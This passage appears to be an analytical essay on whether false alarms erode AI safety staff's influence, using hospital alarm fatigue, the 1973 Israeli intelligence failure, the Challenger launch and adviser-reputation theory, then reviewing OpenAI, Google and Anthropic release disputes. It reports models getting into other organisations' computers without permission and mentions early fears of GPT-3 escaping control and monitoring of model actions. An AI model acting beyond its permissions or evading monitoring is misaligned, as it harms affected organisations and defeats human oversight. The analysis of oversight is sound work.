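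Hospital monitors sound so often that staff may become slow to respond, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded, about 24 an hour. Of the clinical alarms, 87 percent in intensive care and 99 percent on the ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these harmless alarms a child's monitor had produced in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one. The researchers thought alarm fatigue could explain this, but they had not ruled out that nurses were busier at those times.

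Their larger study, published in 2017, shows that the nurses still responded quickly to some alarms. Half of one percent of alarms needed action. A typical response took about ten minutes, but it took about one minute when the monitor signalled a possibly fatal heart rhythm. Nurses also came faster to a child who had already had an alarm that needed treatment. They were ignoring types of alarm that were almost always harmless, which is partly sensible but dangerous on the rare occasion when one is real.

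### Israel in 1973

In the spring of 1973, troop movements and secret reports suggested that Egypt would attack Israel in May. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought war very unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, was less sure and raised the army's readiness, at a cost of tens of millions of Israeli pounds. No attack came. When Egyptian and Syrian forces gathered again that autumn, Zeira again thought war unlikely, and Israel called up most of its reserves only on the morning of October 6. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

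This resembles a cry-wolf effect, but the main change was in the standing of the man who had dismissed the alarm. Historians widely accept that being right when more cautious colleagues were wrong made Zeira more confident and others readier to defer to him. In his memoirs, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, quotes the Israeli defence minister, Moshe Dayan, as saying that he did not take the third time seriously because Sadat had twice made him mobilise at great expense. If accurate, the quotation shows that the earlier alarms directly affected a decision, but it comes from an enemy who was pleased to have fooled Dayan.

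Historians also give other reasons for the surprise, most of which matter more than the false alarms. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, mainly blamed a theory that intelligence officers called "the concept". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Zeira believed this theory both before and after the spring alarm. The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), puts much of the blame on Zeira personally, arguing that he let his superiors believe that special listening devices in Egypt were working when he had not switched them on. If so, they were too reassured by the lack of warnings from the intelligence service, for a reason that had little to do with past false alarms.

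Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian official who spied for Israel, was one of the sources of the spring warning of war, but he kept enough credibility to be useful in October. On the night of October 5 he told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, that war would begin the next day. Zeira still had doubts, but Elazar pressed for mobilisation and Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large call-up. Marwan's earlier mistake did not stop them from acting on a specific warning, especially since other signs had appeared by then, such as the sudden departure of Soviet families from Egypt and Syria.

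It is also uncertain whether the spring alarm was false. Sadat once said that he had planned to attack in May but postponed it, and another time that he had only pretended, to mislead Israel. The case shows that being right about one alarm can give a sceptic too much authority over the next. It is unclear how much this contributed to the October failure, since Zeira might have made the same mistake without his success in May.

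### Which findings carry over to an AI lab

The most reassuring survey results, on how little people notice or resent false alarms, are a poor guide to how executives at an AI company will react. Unlike people who live with tornado sirens, these executives are few in number, know who gave each warning, and see what the company lost by responding. Householders overlook most false alarms, but executives are unlikely to. They may also feel less grateful when there turns out to be no danger, because a family has lost a few minutes in the basement, while a company may have lost weeks to its competitors.

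Hurricane evacuations are a closer comparison to precautions at an AI lab, because they are rare and expensive. Findings on these evacuations suggest that an expensive false alarm doesn't necessarily make people ignore the next warning. But residents could see for themselves that the hurricane existed, whereas an executive usually learns of a model's dangers only through tests that safety staff ran. The hurricane findings are most likely to apply when executives have seen the dangerous behaviour themselves, for example in a record of what the model did.

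As in the road-salting experiment, safety staff who keep quiet to avoid false alarms can probably lose influence through the dangers they miss. They may be tempted to keep quiet if they believe strongly in the cry-wolf effect. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, observes that emergency agencies may likewise play down a threat or delay a warning because they worry that people will tire of the message. The experiment also suggests that executives may stop taking precautions after several expensive weeks in which nothing happened, even if they have been told that the policy is worthwhile in the long run.

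Alarm fatigue matters little for warnings that staff give a few times a year, but it could matter a great deal for software that monitors what models do. OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has tools. If such a system flags thousands of harmless actions, the people who read the flags may slow down as the nurses did. The nurses responded much faster to signs of a fatal heart rhythm, which suggests that the most serious flags should have a separate alarm that rarely sounds for anything else.

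Dixon and colleagues' distinction is also useful for warnings from people. A false alarm about a model gives executives some reason to doubt the same staff's next alarm, but little reason to doubt them when they say a model is safe. If people treat colleagues as they treat machines, executives may doubt both. Doubting the judgments that a model is safe would waste useful information, because a reviewer who is too quick to flag models is unlikely to have passed a dangerous one through carelessness.

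Warnings in a lab cover varied subjects, so any prediction about how colleagues will respond to false alarms is uncertain. Students faced the same choice about the same roads 60 times, but safety staff may warn about hacking one month and about a model that deceives its users the next. After a false alarm, colleagues might doubt only warnings on that subject, or they might doubt the person's warnings on every subject. The studies of weather and machines can't settle this, because their warnings came from a forecaster or a computer aid, not a colleague.

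For this reason the Israeli case is the closest match, though it is a single case with several explanations. A few senior people who knew one another had to judge rare, costly alarms, and when no attack came that spring, the man who had been sceptical gained standing. The same could happen in a lab if an executive overrules a warning and the release goes well. Colleagues may then accept that executive's judgement about the next model without asking why the last one was harmless.

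## How lost credibility changes later decisions

If a false alarm makes executives trust safety staff less, they may discount the staff's warnings about the next model or demand proof of the danger. Staff who expect this may keep quiet, exaggerate or resign. Any of these reactions can lead to a bad release decision, but all of them also occur in organisations where nobody has raised a false alarm.

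### Shrinking the estimate

Suppose safety staff estimate a 5 percent chance that a new model will cause a $1 billion loss. A delay would prevent the loss and cost $10 million, so the action threshold is $10 million / $1 billion, or 1 percent. If the staff are right, the expected loss is $50 million, five times the cost of the delay, and the company should wait. But the executives remember the last false alarm and divide the estimate by ten. That gives 0.5 percent, which is below the threshold, so they release the model.

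The executives may have good reason to divide the staff's risk estimates by ten. If only one in 200 of the dangers that these staff consider 5 percent likely turns out to be real, the expected loss is 5 units and the release is sensible. The discount does harm when it is larger than the staff's record justifies, or when executives based it on experience with weak models and still apply it to strong ones.

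If a company acts on any danger of at least 1 percent but divides its safety staff's estimates by ten, the discount changes its decision only when staff put the danger between 1 and 10 percent. The company could therefore discount its safety staff heavily for years without harmful consequences.

The same discount can cost much more when the model is stronger:

| | Loss if the danger is real | Cost of delay | Threshold | Staff's estimate after the discount | Decision |
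|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Current model** | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.5% | Release: expected loss of 50 to save 10 |
| **Stronger model, costlier delay** | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.5% | Release: expected loss of 500 to save 100 |
| **Stronger model, same cost of delay** | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% | Delay |

A stronger model can do more damage, but it would probably also earn more, so delaying it would cost more too. If the possible damage and the cost of delay both grow tenfold, so does the cost of the mistake. If only the possible damage grows tenfold, the threshold for delay falls to 0.1 percent, and even the discounted estimate justifies a delay. But executives who keep using the older model's 1 percent threshold will accept an expected loss of 500 to save 10.

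Inside a lab, discounting would appear as a gap between the probability that safety staff wrote down and the one that executives used. This gap is weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect, because people discount most advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice and found that they favoured their own opinions. They attribute this to people knowing the reasons for their own view but not the adviser's. *Seeking advice*, a later paper, describes this preference as the most consistent finding in the field, even though averaging several people's estimates usually works better. An executive whose own estimate of the danger is 0.1 percent would probably lower a 5 percent estimate even from a team with a perfect record.

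Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. That makes it more plausible that a single false alarm could do lasting damage. To show that one had, someone would need to find that the gap widened afterward.

### Having to prove the danger

At 5 percent, staff can't show that the model in the example is dangerous, because it is probably harmless, and its developers can't show that it is safe, because the danger is above the threshold. The decision depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI's rules of November 2026 place that burden on the people who want to release a model, whereas Miles Brundage had feared that the company was moving it onto those who want to wait. The burden can also move during a meeting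 without anyone changing a rule, as it did on the night before the space shuttle Challenger was launched.

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and rubber hardens in the cold. On the coldest launch so far, when the rings were at 53 degrees, more soot had escaped past them than on any other flight. In a teleconference that evening, the engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees.

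The NASA managers objected. They asked Roger Boisjoly, an expert on the seals, to quantify his concern, and he said he lacked the data. Someone pointed out that soot had also escaped on a launch at 75 degrees. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's people then left the call for half an hour. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

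Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Normally, he said, they had to show that the shuttle was ready. Lund remembered the same reversal and said he should have noticed it at the time. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail in the cold, because five of them held.

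The managers had arguments too. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, noted that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing rules. An O-ring had sealed at 30 degrees in a test device, though not in a real joint, and each joint had a second ring as a backup. NASA officials said they had rejected the engineers' first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* (1986). So they may have doubted the evidence without thinking any less of the engineers.

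Nobody who testified about the meeting complained of earlier false alarms by Boisjoly or his colleagues. But to anyone who judged by results, an earlier restriction on launches must have looked like a false alarm. NASA formally imposed it after a seal failed on a flight in 1985, and Mulloy then waived it six times in a row. The shuttle came back each time, although the danger was real all along.

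The commission mainly blamed pressure and poor communication. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer", and that the officials who made the final decision never learned of the dispute. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed that misconduct explained the launch. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called it a mistake by managers who had the information and had heard the warning, but had gradually come to see damaged seals as normal. In her account, as summarised in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA's repairs seemed to work, the shuttle kept returning, and the engineers lacked the data to persuade managers that this flight was different.

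The two accounts overlap, since the commission also found that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the faulty joint as an acceptable risk. They differ on whether better communication would have prevented the launch. The commission thought that officials who knew all the facts would very probably have stopped it, and the launch director testified that he would have. But he testified after seven people had died, when almost anyone would have said the same. If Vaughan is right, senior officials with the same experience of successful flights might have launched even if they had known all the facts. Her view seems more useful for an AI company, where executives often hear the warning.

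The burden of proof has shifted to safety staff if reviewers ask them for evidence of danger but ask nobody for evidence of safety, or if reviewers approve a release after inconclusive tests. Competition could also cause this shift, as could an open decision by the leadership to take more risk. Lost credibility is the more likely cause if reviewers demand more proof from staff who have raised a false alarm than from other staff who object to a release.

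### Keeping quiet

Staff who fear losing influence over a false alarm warn less readily, even if they want that influence only in order to do good. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, analysed an adviser who helps the same decision-maker twice. The adviser may want what the decision-maker wants, or may be biased towards one answer whatever the evidence. In a lab, the biased adviser would be someone who wants to delay every model. The argument then goes as follows:

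1. A biased adviser says "dangerous" more often than an honest one.
2. Executives therefore trust anyone who says "dangerous" a little less, even if the warning proves correct.
3. An honest adviser who wants to influence the second decision now has a reason to say "safe" in the first, even if the evidence points to danger.
4. The more often honest advisers do this, the more a warning looks like a sign of bias. In the end even a biased adviser gains nothing by warning, and executives learn nothing from either.

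Suppose executives are 70 percent confident that their adviser is honest, an honest adviser reads the evidence correctly three times in four, and a biased one always warns. By Morris's formulas, a false alarm should lower the executives' confidence to 37 percent, and even a correct warning should lower it to 64 percent. If the adviser says "safe", they can be certain the adviser is honest, because a biased one would never say that.

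Honest advice breaks down completely if the second decision is sufficiently more important than the first. With the numbers above, and a biased adviser who cares equally about both decisions, an honest adviser would start to hold back only if the second decision mattered about 21 times as much as the first. Most advisers are probably far from that point, but safety staff who believe the really dangerous model is still two years away might be close to it, and they could stay silent about smaller dangers to save their credibility for that model. Morris points out that advisers fall silent for this reason only when the present decision is relatively unimportant. That limits the damage, though executives also lose the chance to learn from small matters how good their adviser is.

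His result assumes that the adviser can't prove what the evidence was, that the decision-maker can't promise in advance how to respond, and that everyone knows which way a biased adviser would lean. The first assumption often fails in a lab, because colleagues can rerun a test. The effect can also reverse. In *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, Chen and Ishida (2014) found conditions in which unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular side for the sake of their reputation.

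Other advisers are afraid of looking incompetent. In *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed an expert who wants only to seem well informed. In their simplest case, the expert sees an imperfect signal and gives one of two answers, and the person judging the expert later learns the truth. A correct answer improves the expert's reputation, so the expert gives whichever answer is more likely to be right. Applied to a lab, the expert reports honestly only if the probability that the model is dangerous, before any test, is in this range:

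(1 − t) / 2 ≤ probability of danger ≤ (1 + t) / 2

Here t is the expert's expected ability, from 0 for someone who guesses to 1 for someone who is always right. An expert with an ability of 0.6 reads the evidence correctly 80 percent of the time, and will be honest if the initial probability of danger is between 20 and 80 percent. If only 2 percent of models are dangerous, an alarming test result raises that probability to about 7.5 percent. The model is still probably safe, so an expert who wants to look accurate says "safe". Executives who understand this will learn nothing, because the expert would have said "safe" after a reassuring result too. Yet a company with a threshold of 1 percent would badly want to know about a danger of 7.5 percent. The expert would report the alarming result honestly only if they were right at least 98 percent of the time.

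In a companion article, *Professional advice* (2006), the same economists let the strength of the evidence vary. They found that an expert can convey at most which way the evidence points, not how strongly. If one outcome already seems nearly certain, the expert can convey nothing. This is a serious loss for a company that would release a model at a 0.5 percent risk but hold it back at 5 percent.

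The experts in both articles care only about their reputation. Safety staff presumably also care whether a model hurts anyone, so the theory describes a pressure on them but can't predict how many will give in to it.

A lab where this was happening would receive fewer formal warnings, but the same worries would still appear in test notes and private messages. Fewer warnings alone could just mean safer models or better safeguards. Silence in a meeting is also hard to interpret. At the end of the Challenger teleconference, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the decision to launch, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly still opposed the launch, and he doesn't seem to have been protecting his reputation. He testified that he stopped arguing when he saw that nobody was listening, and that he believed managers had the right to decide.

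### Exaggerating

Staff who know that executives will divide their risk estimate by ten can multiply it by ten first. If they believe the risk is 5 percent, they say 50 percent, the executives discount it to 5, and the company delays the model, as it should.

Inflating the odds stops working once executives can compare the warnings with the facts. Suppose staff report a 5 percent risk as 50 percent on five occasions, and further tests later settle each case. If the real odds were 5 percent every time, there is a 77 percent chance that all five dangers prove absent. If the odds had really been 50 percent, that chance would have been only 3 percent. The executives will reasonably conclude that the staff inflate their numbers, and may start dividing them by a hundred. The staff could then no longer convey a 5 percent risk, because they would have to claim an impossible 500 percent. Even if the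 original discount was unfair, executives now need one to correct for the staff's inflation.

Lost credibility mainly harms honest colleagues. If executives divide every estimate from the team by the same factor of 100, they will treat a researcher's sincere estimate of 5 percent as 0.05 percent. That researcher must then exaggerate too or have no influence.

Ottaviani and Sørensen found an incentive to exaggerate for a different reason. Able experts hold extreme views more often because they have better information. An expert who knows their own ability can therefore look more able by sounding more extreme, if listeners take the stated opinion at face value. This could lead to excessive reassurance as easily as to excessive alarm. A rational listener allows for the exaggeration and isn't fooled on average, but still can't tell which experts exaggerated. The result gives some support to the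 idea that concern for reputation distorts advice, but it doesn't show that experts exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say.

If safety staff give higher probabilities in formal warnings than in private or in an anonymous survey, they may be exaggerating. The figures could also differ because a new test was run in between, or because one covers the model's behaviour during testing and the other covers its whole period of use. Not everyone exaggerates under pressure. When NASA asked Boisjoly for a figure, he admitted that he had none, and he lost the argument.

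### Leaving

Staff who think the danger is greatest have the most reason to resign after executives overrule them. They believe they are helping to build something harmful, and they have lost the influence that might have justified staying.

When the staff most worried about a model resign, the company's view of it can change even if nobody has learned anything new about it. Suppose ten people assess a model. Two put the danger at 20 percent and the other eight at 0.5 percent, for an average of 4.4 percent. If the two resign, the average falls to 0.5 percent. A company that releases models only when the average is below 1 percent would delay this one before the resignations and release it afterwards. If the two were wrong, the new estimate is better than the old one.

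The eight people who remain on the team will probably raise fewer false alarms, so the team may regain credibility just as it becomes more likely to miss a danger. Executives may take the calmer reports as confirmation that the earlier ones were exaggerated.

Lost credibility may also drive out the safety staff with the highest risk estimates, though this is conjecture. The models of Morris and of Ottaviani and Sørensen don't cover this possibility because the adviser in them can't quit. If it happens in a lab, the people with the highest estimates should leave soon after executives overrule them, and the team's estimates should then fall without any new test results. But skilled researchers also leave for better offers, or because a share sale has made them rich. Some may object to building the technology at all and would have left even if executives had heeded every warning. Anyone attributing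 a resignation to lost credibility should check whether executives had overruled that person, and whether they mentioned an earlier false alarm when they did.

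## Whether earlier false alarms weakened safety staff between 2020 and 2025

On several occasions between 2020 and 2025, managers at OpenAI and Google overruled safety staff or skipped or rushed their reviews. If GPT-2's reputation had damaged the staff's credibility, someone in these disputes might have brought it up, but the public accounts contain almost no sign that anyone did. People who were there blame money, rivals and personal distrust far more often, though many had left unhappy or were talking to reporters in secret.

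### GPT-3 and the programming interface

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, through an application programming interface (API), which let customers send the model text and get a reply without having a copy of it. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book of that name, says the safety team thought this especially dangerous because GPT-3 was good at writing code, and worried that such a program could rewrite its own code and escape human control. OpenAI launched the API anyway. The team kept asking for tighter controls but mostly did not get them.

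GPT-3 did not rewrite itself, so this warning could easily be seen as a false alarm, or as an early one if a later model does rewrite itself. A different kind of misuse did occur in 2021, when an app that the start-up Latitude built on GPT-3 produced sexual material about children.

OpenAI had taken some account of its cautious employees' concerns. For his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane drew on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021. An OpenAI employee he calls Cameron said the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months out of concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), then made it long and dull to avoid attention. Another, called Robin, saw the API as "unfinished business from GPT-2". Through the API, OpenAI could watch what customers did and cut off anyone who broke its rules, which it could not do once people had downloaded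 a model. When it announced Amodei's departure in December 2020, OpenAI still described the API as a way to "safely access" its models (OpenAI, 2020).

OpenAI's GPT-3 API controlled copying better than the staged release of GPT-2 had. Outsiders reproduced GPT-2 within four to seven months, but Shevlane knew of no open version of GPT-3 about two years after OpenAI trained it. The API was also the company's first commercial product. Cameron recalled that it began as an internal research tool, and that colleagues soon realised they could sell it and please Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion. Early customers' demonstrations then gave GPT-3 the publicity its authors had tried to avoid.

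Accounts of this period mention GPT-2 as a reason for caution. According to Hao's book, Dario Amodei, who helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, accepted that larger models could worsen the dangers OpenAI had warned about in 2019. He wanted to build GPT-3 as fast as possible to get ahead of less careful developers, then delay its release. Participants do not mention a colleague answering that the 2019 warning had been wrong, though one may have.

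Shevlane quotes an outside AI researcher who wrote in 2020 that if the field raised the spectre of AGI with every breakthrough, "people will just stop taking us seriously". This was a prediction about AI researchers in general, and it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI had stopped listening.

### The departures that led to Anthropic

At the end of 2020 Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues left OpenAI and went on to found Anthropic. GPT-2 probably hadn't destroyed Amodei's standing, judging by a Wall Street Journal account of the split, reprinted by To Vima. In November 2019, the month OpenAI published the full model and reported no strong evidence of misuse, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the board that Amodei would report directly to him. Amodei had asked to become vice president of research, and Altman had agreed. Companies don't usually promote someone whose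 credibility has just collapsed, though OpenAI also had good reason to value Amodei for building the model, whatever it thought of the warning.

In the same e-mail, Altman wrote that Amodei had agreed not to denigrate projects he didn't believe in. Colleagues may therefore also have found him too negative, though about research bets and not necessarily about danger.

Most of the Journal's story concerns authority and credit. The siblings kept Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, off the language-model project. Amodei was angry that he learned late about Altman and Brockman's plan to meet Barack Obama. In 2020 Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied. When Altman later came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

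These demands are about power, but someone who thinks a technology could kill millions of people has a reason to want power over it. Hao (2025) writes in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book, that Anthropic's founders fundamentally disagreed with Altman about how seriously to take that possibility. Amodei saw Altman's secrecy over the Microsoft deal, and his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, as a threat to humanity. Amodei put it more mildly to Fortune (2023), saying his group believed more strongly than most colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that they also needed work on alignment, which means giving them the right values.

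The split also fits poorly with the idea that discredited safety staff resign and leave a calmer team behind. OpenAI's main alignment team had seven members at the time. Two years later, four of them still worked there and none worked at Anthropic. Many who left with Amodei cared about safety but worked in other roles, often in engineering.

### The first Claude

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in early 2022 and kept it private. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI at one point considered launching one of its own chat tools in March 2023. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022 instead, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

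Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Amodei later said he had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time for safety, and that delaying Claude's release had been "very commercially expensive". He is Anthropic's chief executive and was speaking on an investor's podcast, and his recollection flatters the company. But Anthropic had already explained in March 2023 that it chose to use Claude for safety research first, and released it once public models had nearly caught up.

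In this case the people who were worried also ran the company, so no one had to persuade a sceptical executive. Their worry was reasonable, since a race began as soon as a rival released a chatbot, but the delay could not prevent it. An executive might well conclude that holding back is pointless, even though the danger was real. A company can therefore lose patience with precautions without anyone having raised a false alarm, though there is no good evidence that this happened at Anthropic.

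### Google's researchers and reviewers

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google, wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the dangers of large language models, including their energy use, the unexamined text they learn from, and their tendency to mislead readers. According to SuperSummary, a manager told Gebru to retract the paper, she offered to make changes, and Google fired her. Google called it a resignation and claimed that the paper distorted the data. Whether sincere or a pretext, that complaint was about this paper's evidence, not an earlier false alarm.

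Google held back its chatbots until ChatGPT appeared. Deck (2025) recounts in *The True Threat of OpenAI* that Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022 because ChatGPT threatened the search business. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. The New York Times reported soon afterwards that two Google reviewers had tried to stop the launch because Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Bloomberg reported that the head of their group, Jen Gennai, had overruled their assessment, and that one employee had found that Bard gave scuba-diving advice that could have killed someone.

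Gennai disputed this account. She said she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed it to senior leaders, who decided that a limited, experimental launch was acceptable. In her version, the leaders heard the staff's concerns but overruled them. The staff were right that Bard would say false things, as it had already done in Google's advertisement, but nobody has traced a death to Bard.

None of this reporting mentions a previous mistake by the reviewers. The closest thing to a discredited alarm at Google was engineer Blake Lemoine's claim in 2022 that LaMDA, the model behind Bard, was sentient. Google rejected the claim and fired him. But Lemoine was mainly worried about how the model was treated, while the reviewers were worried about people who might believe its answers.

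### Skipped and shortened reviews at OpenAI

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in India before a joint Microsoft-OpenAI safety committee had approved it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's board about the test. He also told the board that the committee had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, described the test when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that she said this model was not a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents" for more powerful ones. She did not claim that the model was dangerous, so the absence of harm could not prove her wrong. Musk's lawyers made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a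 later model. They said that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit organisations whom they had hired, assumed the allegation was true and called such conduct unacceptable even if the model turned out to be safe.

In May 2024 OpenAI announced its GPT-4o model. Two months later the Washington Post reported that staff had fitted the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew the results. A member of the Preparedness team told the paper that a week had been enough to finish the tests but was not the best way to do them. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful.

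Jan Leike resigned in the same week as the GPT-4o launch. He had helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had secured by then. He said he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team, saying it was spreading the work across the company, and Leike joined Anthropic.

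OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, AGI Readiness, later that year. Its members could look for other jobs in the company, but she told the court that she saw none in which she could do the work she cared about, according to The Mendocino Voice. She thought OpenAI had become more interested in products and less in research. The decision could equally mean that executives valued the team's advice less than before, that they wanted its skills inside product teams, or that they no longer wanted to pay for research on distant problems.

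In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. A person testing the forthcoming model o3 called this reckless. Another, who had tested GPT-4, said some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process faster. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save much more time on tests that people have already designed than on finding dangers nobody has thought of.

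The report appeared about a month after OpenAI published its statement calling its caution over GPT-2 outsized. These two events look more like the cry-wolf effect than any other pair in these years. But ten months before that statement, OpenAI had already compressed the GPT-4o tests into a week, and nobody quoted on the new schedule is known to have mentioned GPT-2.

### Who is telling the story

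Most of this evidence comes from people with grievances. Campbell testified for Musk, who owns a competing AI company. Amodei runs another. Leike was explaining why he had quit, and the newspapers relied on unnamed employees. Deck writes that Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI staff and executives and saw internal messages, but that OpenAI withdrew an invitation for her to interview employees at its headquarters. Hao at least does not side with the staff who fear extinction. She thinks AI's present harms matter more, and according to SuperSummary she treats such fears as self-serving mythology.

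Safety staff who feel that executives listened to them have little reason to contact a reporter or a lawyer, so the record probably exaggerates how often companies overrule safety staff. It probably also understates how often an old false alarm affected a decision. An executive could think "they said this about GPT-2 as well" without writing it down, and an employee whose warning had turned out to be wrong would not want to bring it up.

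In six cases covered here, a company overruled or hurried its safety staff, or bypassed their review: the GPT-3 API, Gebru's paper, the test in India, Bard, GPT-4o and the shorter tests of 2025. No public account says that earlier false alarms played a part in any of them. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that false alarms played a part in all six or in none. If they did, and each case had a one-in-five chance of producing a public account that said so, there would still be a 26 percent chance of seeing no such account. The lack of accounts should then lower the person's belief that false alarms played a part from 50 percent to about 21 percent. If each case had a one-in-two chance, that belief should fall below 2 percent. The one-in-five chance seems more realistic, so the lack of accounts is evidence against the cry-wolf explanation but can't refute it.

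### The rival explanations

Each explanation for an ignored warning predicts something that investigators could look for in a company's records.

| Explanation | What the records should contain |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Executives reject warnings about profitable products but accept equally strong ones about research that earns nothing |
| Competition | Warnings lose force when a rival is about to launch, whoever gives them |
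| Disputes over authority | The same people also fight about credit, staffing and who reports to whom |
| Honest disagreement | Executives privately put the danger low, and did so before any false alarm |
| Lost credibility | Executives give less weight to staff who have raised a false alarm than to others with equally good evidence |

Revenue plausibly influences almost every decision at OpenAI. The company accepted a warning about GPT-2 when it had nothing to sell, but later overruled one about GPT-3 when it had a product and a large investor. Altman argued in court that the for-profit structure that made this possible was the only way to raise the money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). But GPT-2 gained its reputation as a false alarm in the same period, so comparing the two releases can't show which change mattered.

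Google is a better test because it had no false alarm like OpenAI's over GPT-2, yet it overruled its reviewers within four months of ChatGPT's launch. Competition explains that timing well. It also fits the timing of GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced the day before Google's annual developer conference. A company under competitive pressure can evidently ignore safety warnings even without an earlier false alarm. It is still unclear whether OpenAI's executives would have allowed more time for tests if they had thought better of the people running them. One way to find out would be to compare launches close to a rival's event with other launches. If competition was the cause, testers should have had noticeably more time when no rival's event was close.

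Disputes over authority explain the departures of 2020 better than any other cause, and they were also part of the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023. In these disputes, the people who had lost credibility were usually executives. Tasha McCauley, a board member who voted to remove Altman, testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

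The attempt to remove Altman may have hurt safety staff more than the GPT-2 episode did. Fortune (2025) describes a mass revolt by employees, after which he returned within days. McCauley and another director left the board, and Campbell worried that their replacements had less experience with safety. This is conjecture, but colleagues who connected the firing with fears about AI could have come to see anyone with such fears as a threat to the company. That loss of credibility would come from a failed attempt to remove a chief executive, not from a mistaken warning about a model.

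Honest disagreement is the hardest explanation to tell apart from lost credibility. By 2024 OpenAI had released several generations of models without a catastrophe, and an executive could reasonably have grown less worried about the next one while still respecting the staff who tested it. Such an executive would discount a warning from a newcomer as much as one from someone who had worked on GPT-2. To check whether executives treated the two alike, researchers would need the original warnings, the names of the people who gave them and the estimates executives used when they decided, but nobody outside the companies has these records.

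## Warnings of 2025 and 2026 and what followed them

Outsiders can check the warnings of 2025 and 2026 more easily than the one about GPT-2, because companies published more of their evidence and independent researchers tested some of the models. The warnings concerned biological weapons, hacking, and models that act without permission. Later evidence has not settled whether the biology warnings were right. It confirmed much of what Anthropic had claimed about the hacking skills of a model called Mythos, but did not establish how much harm would follow. The warnings about models acting without permission came true in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had got into other organisations' computers.

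### Precautions against biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models had. The protections were meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop thieves from copying it. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, but its policy called for them unless the company could show that a model was well below the danger threshold. Anthropic had considered the same step for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and decided against it, which suggests that it wasn't flagging every model regardless of the evidence.

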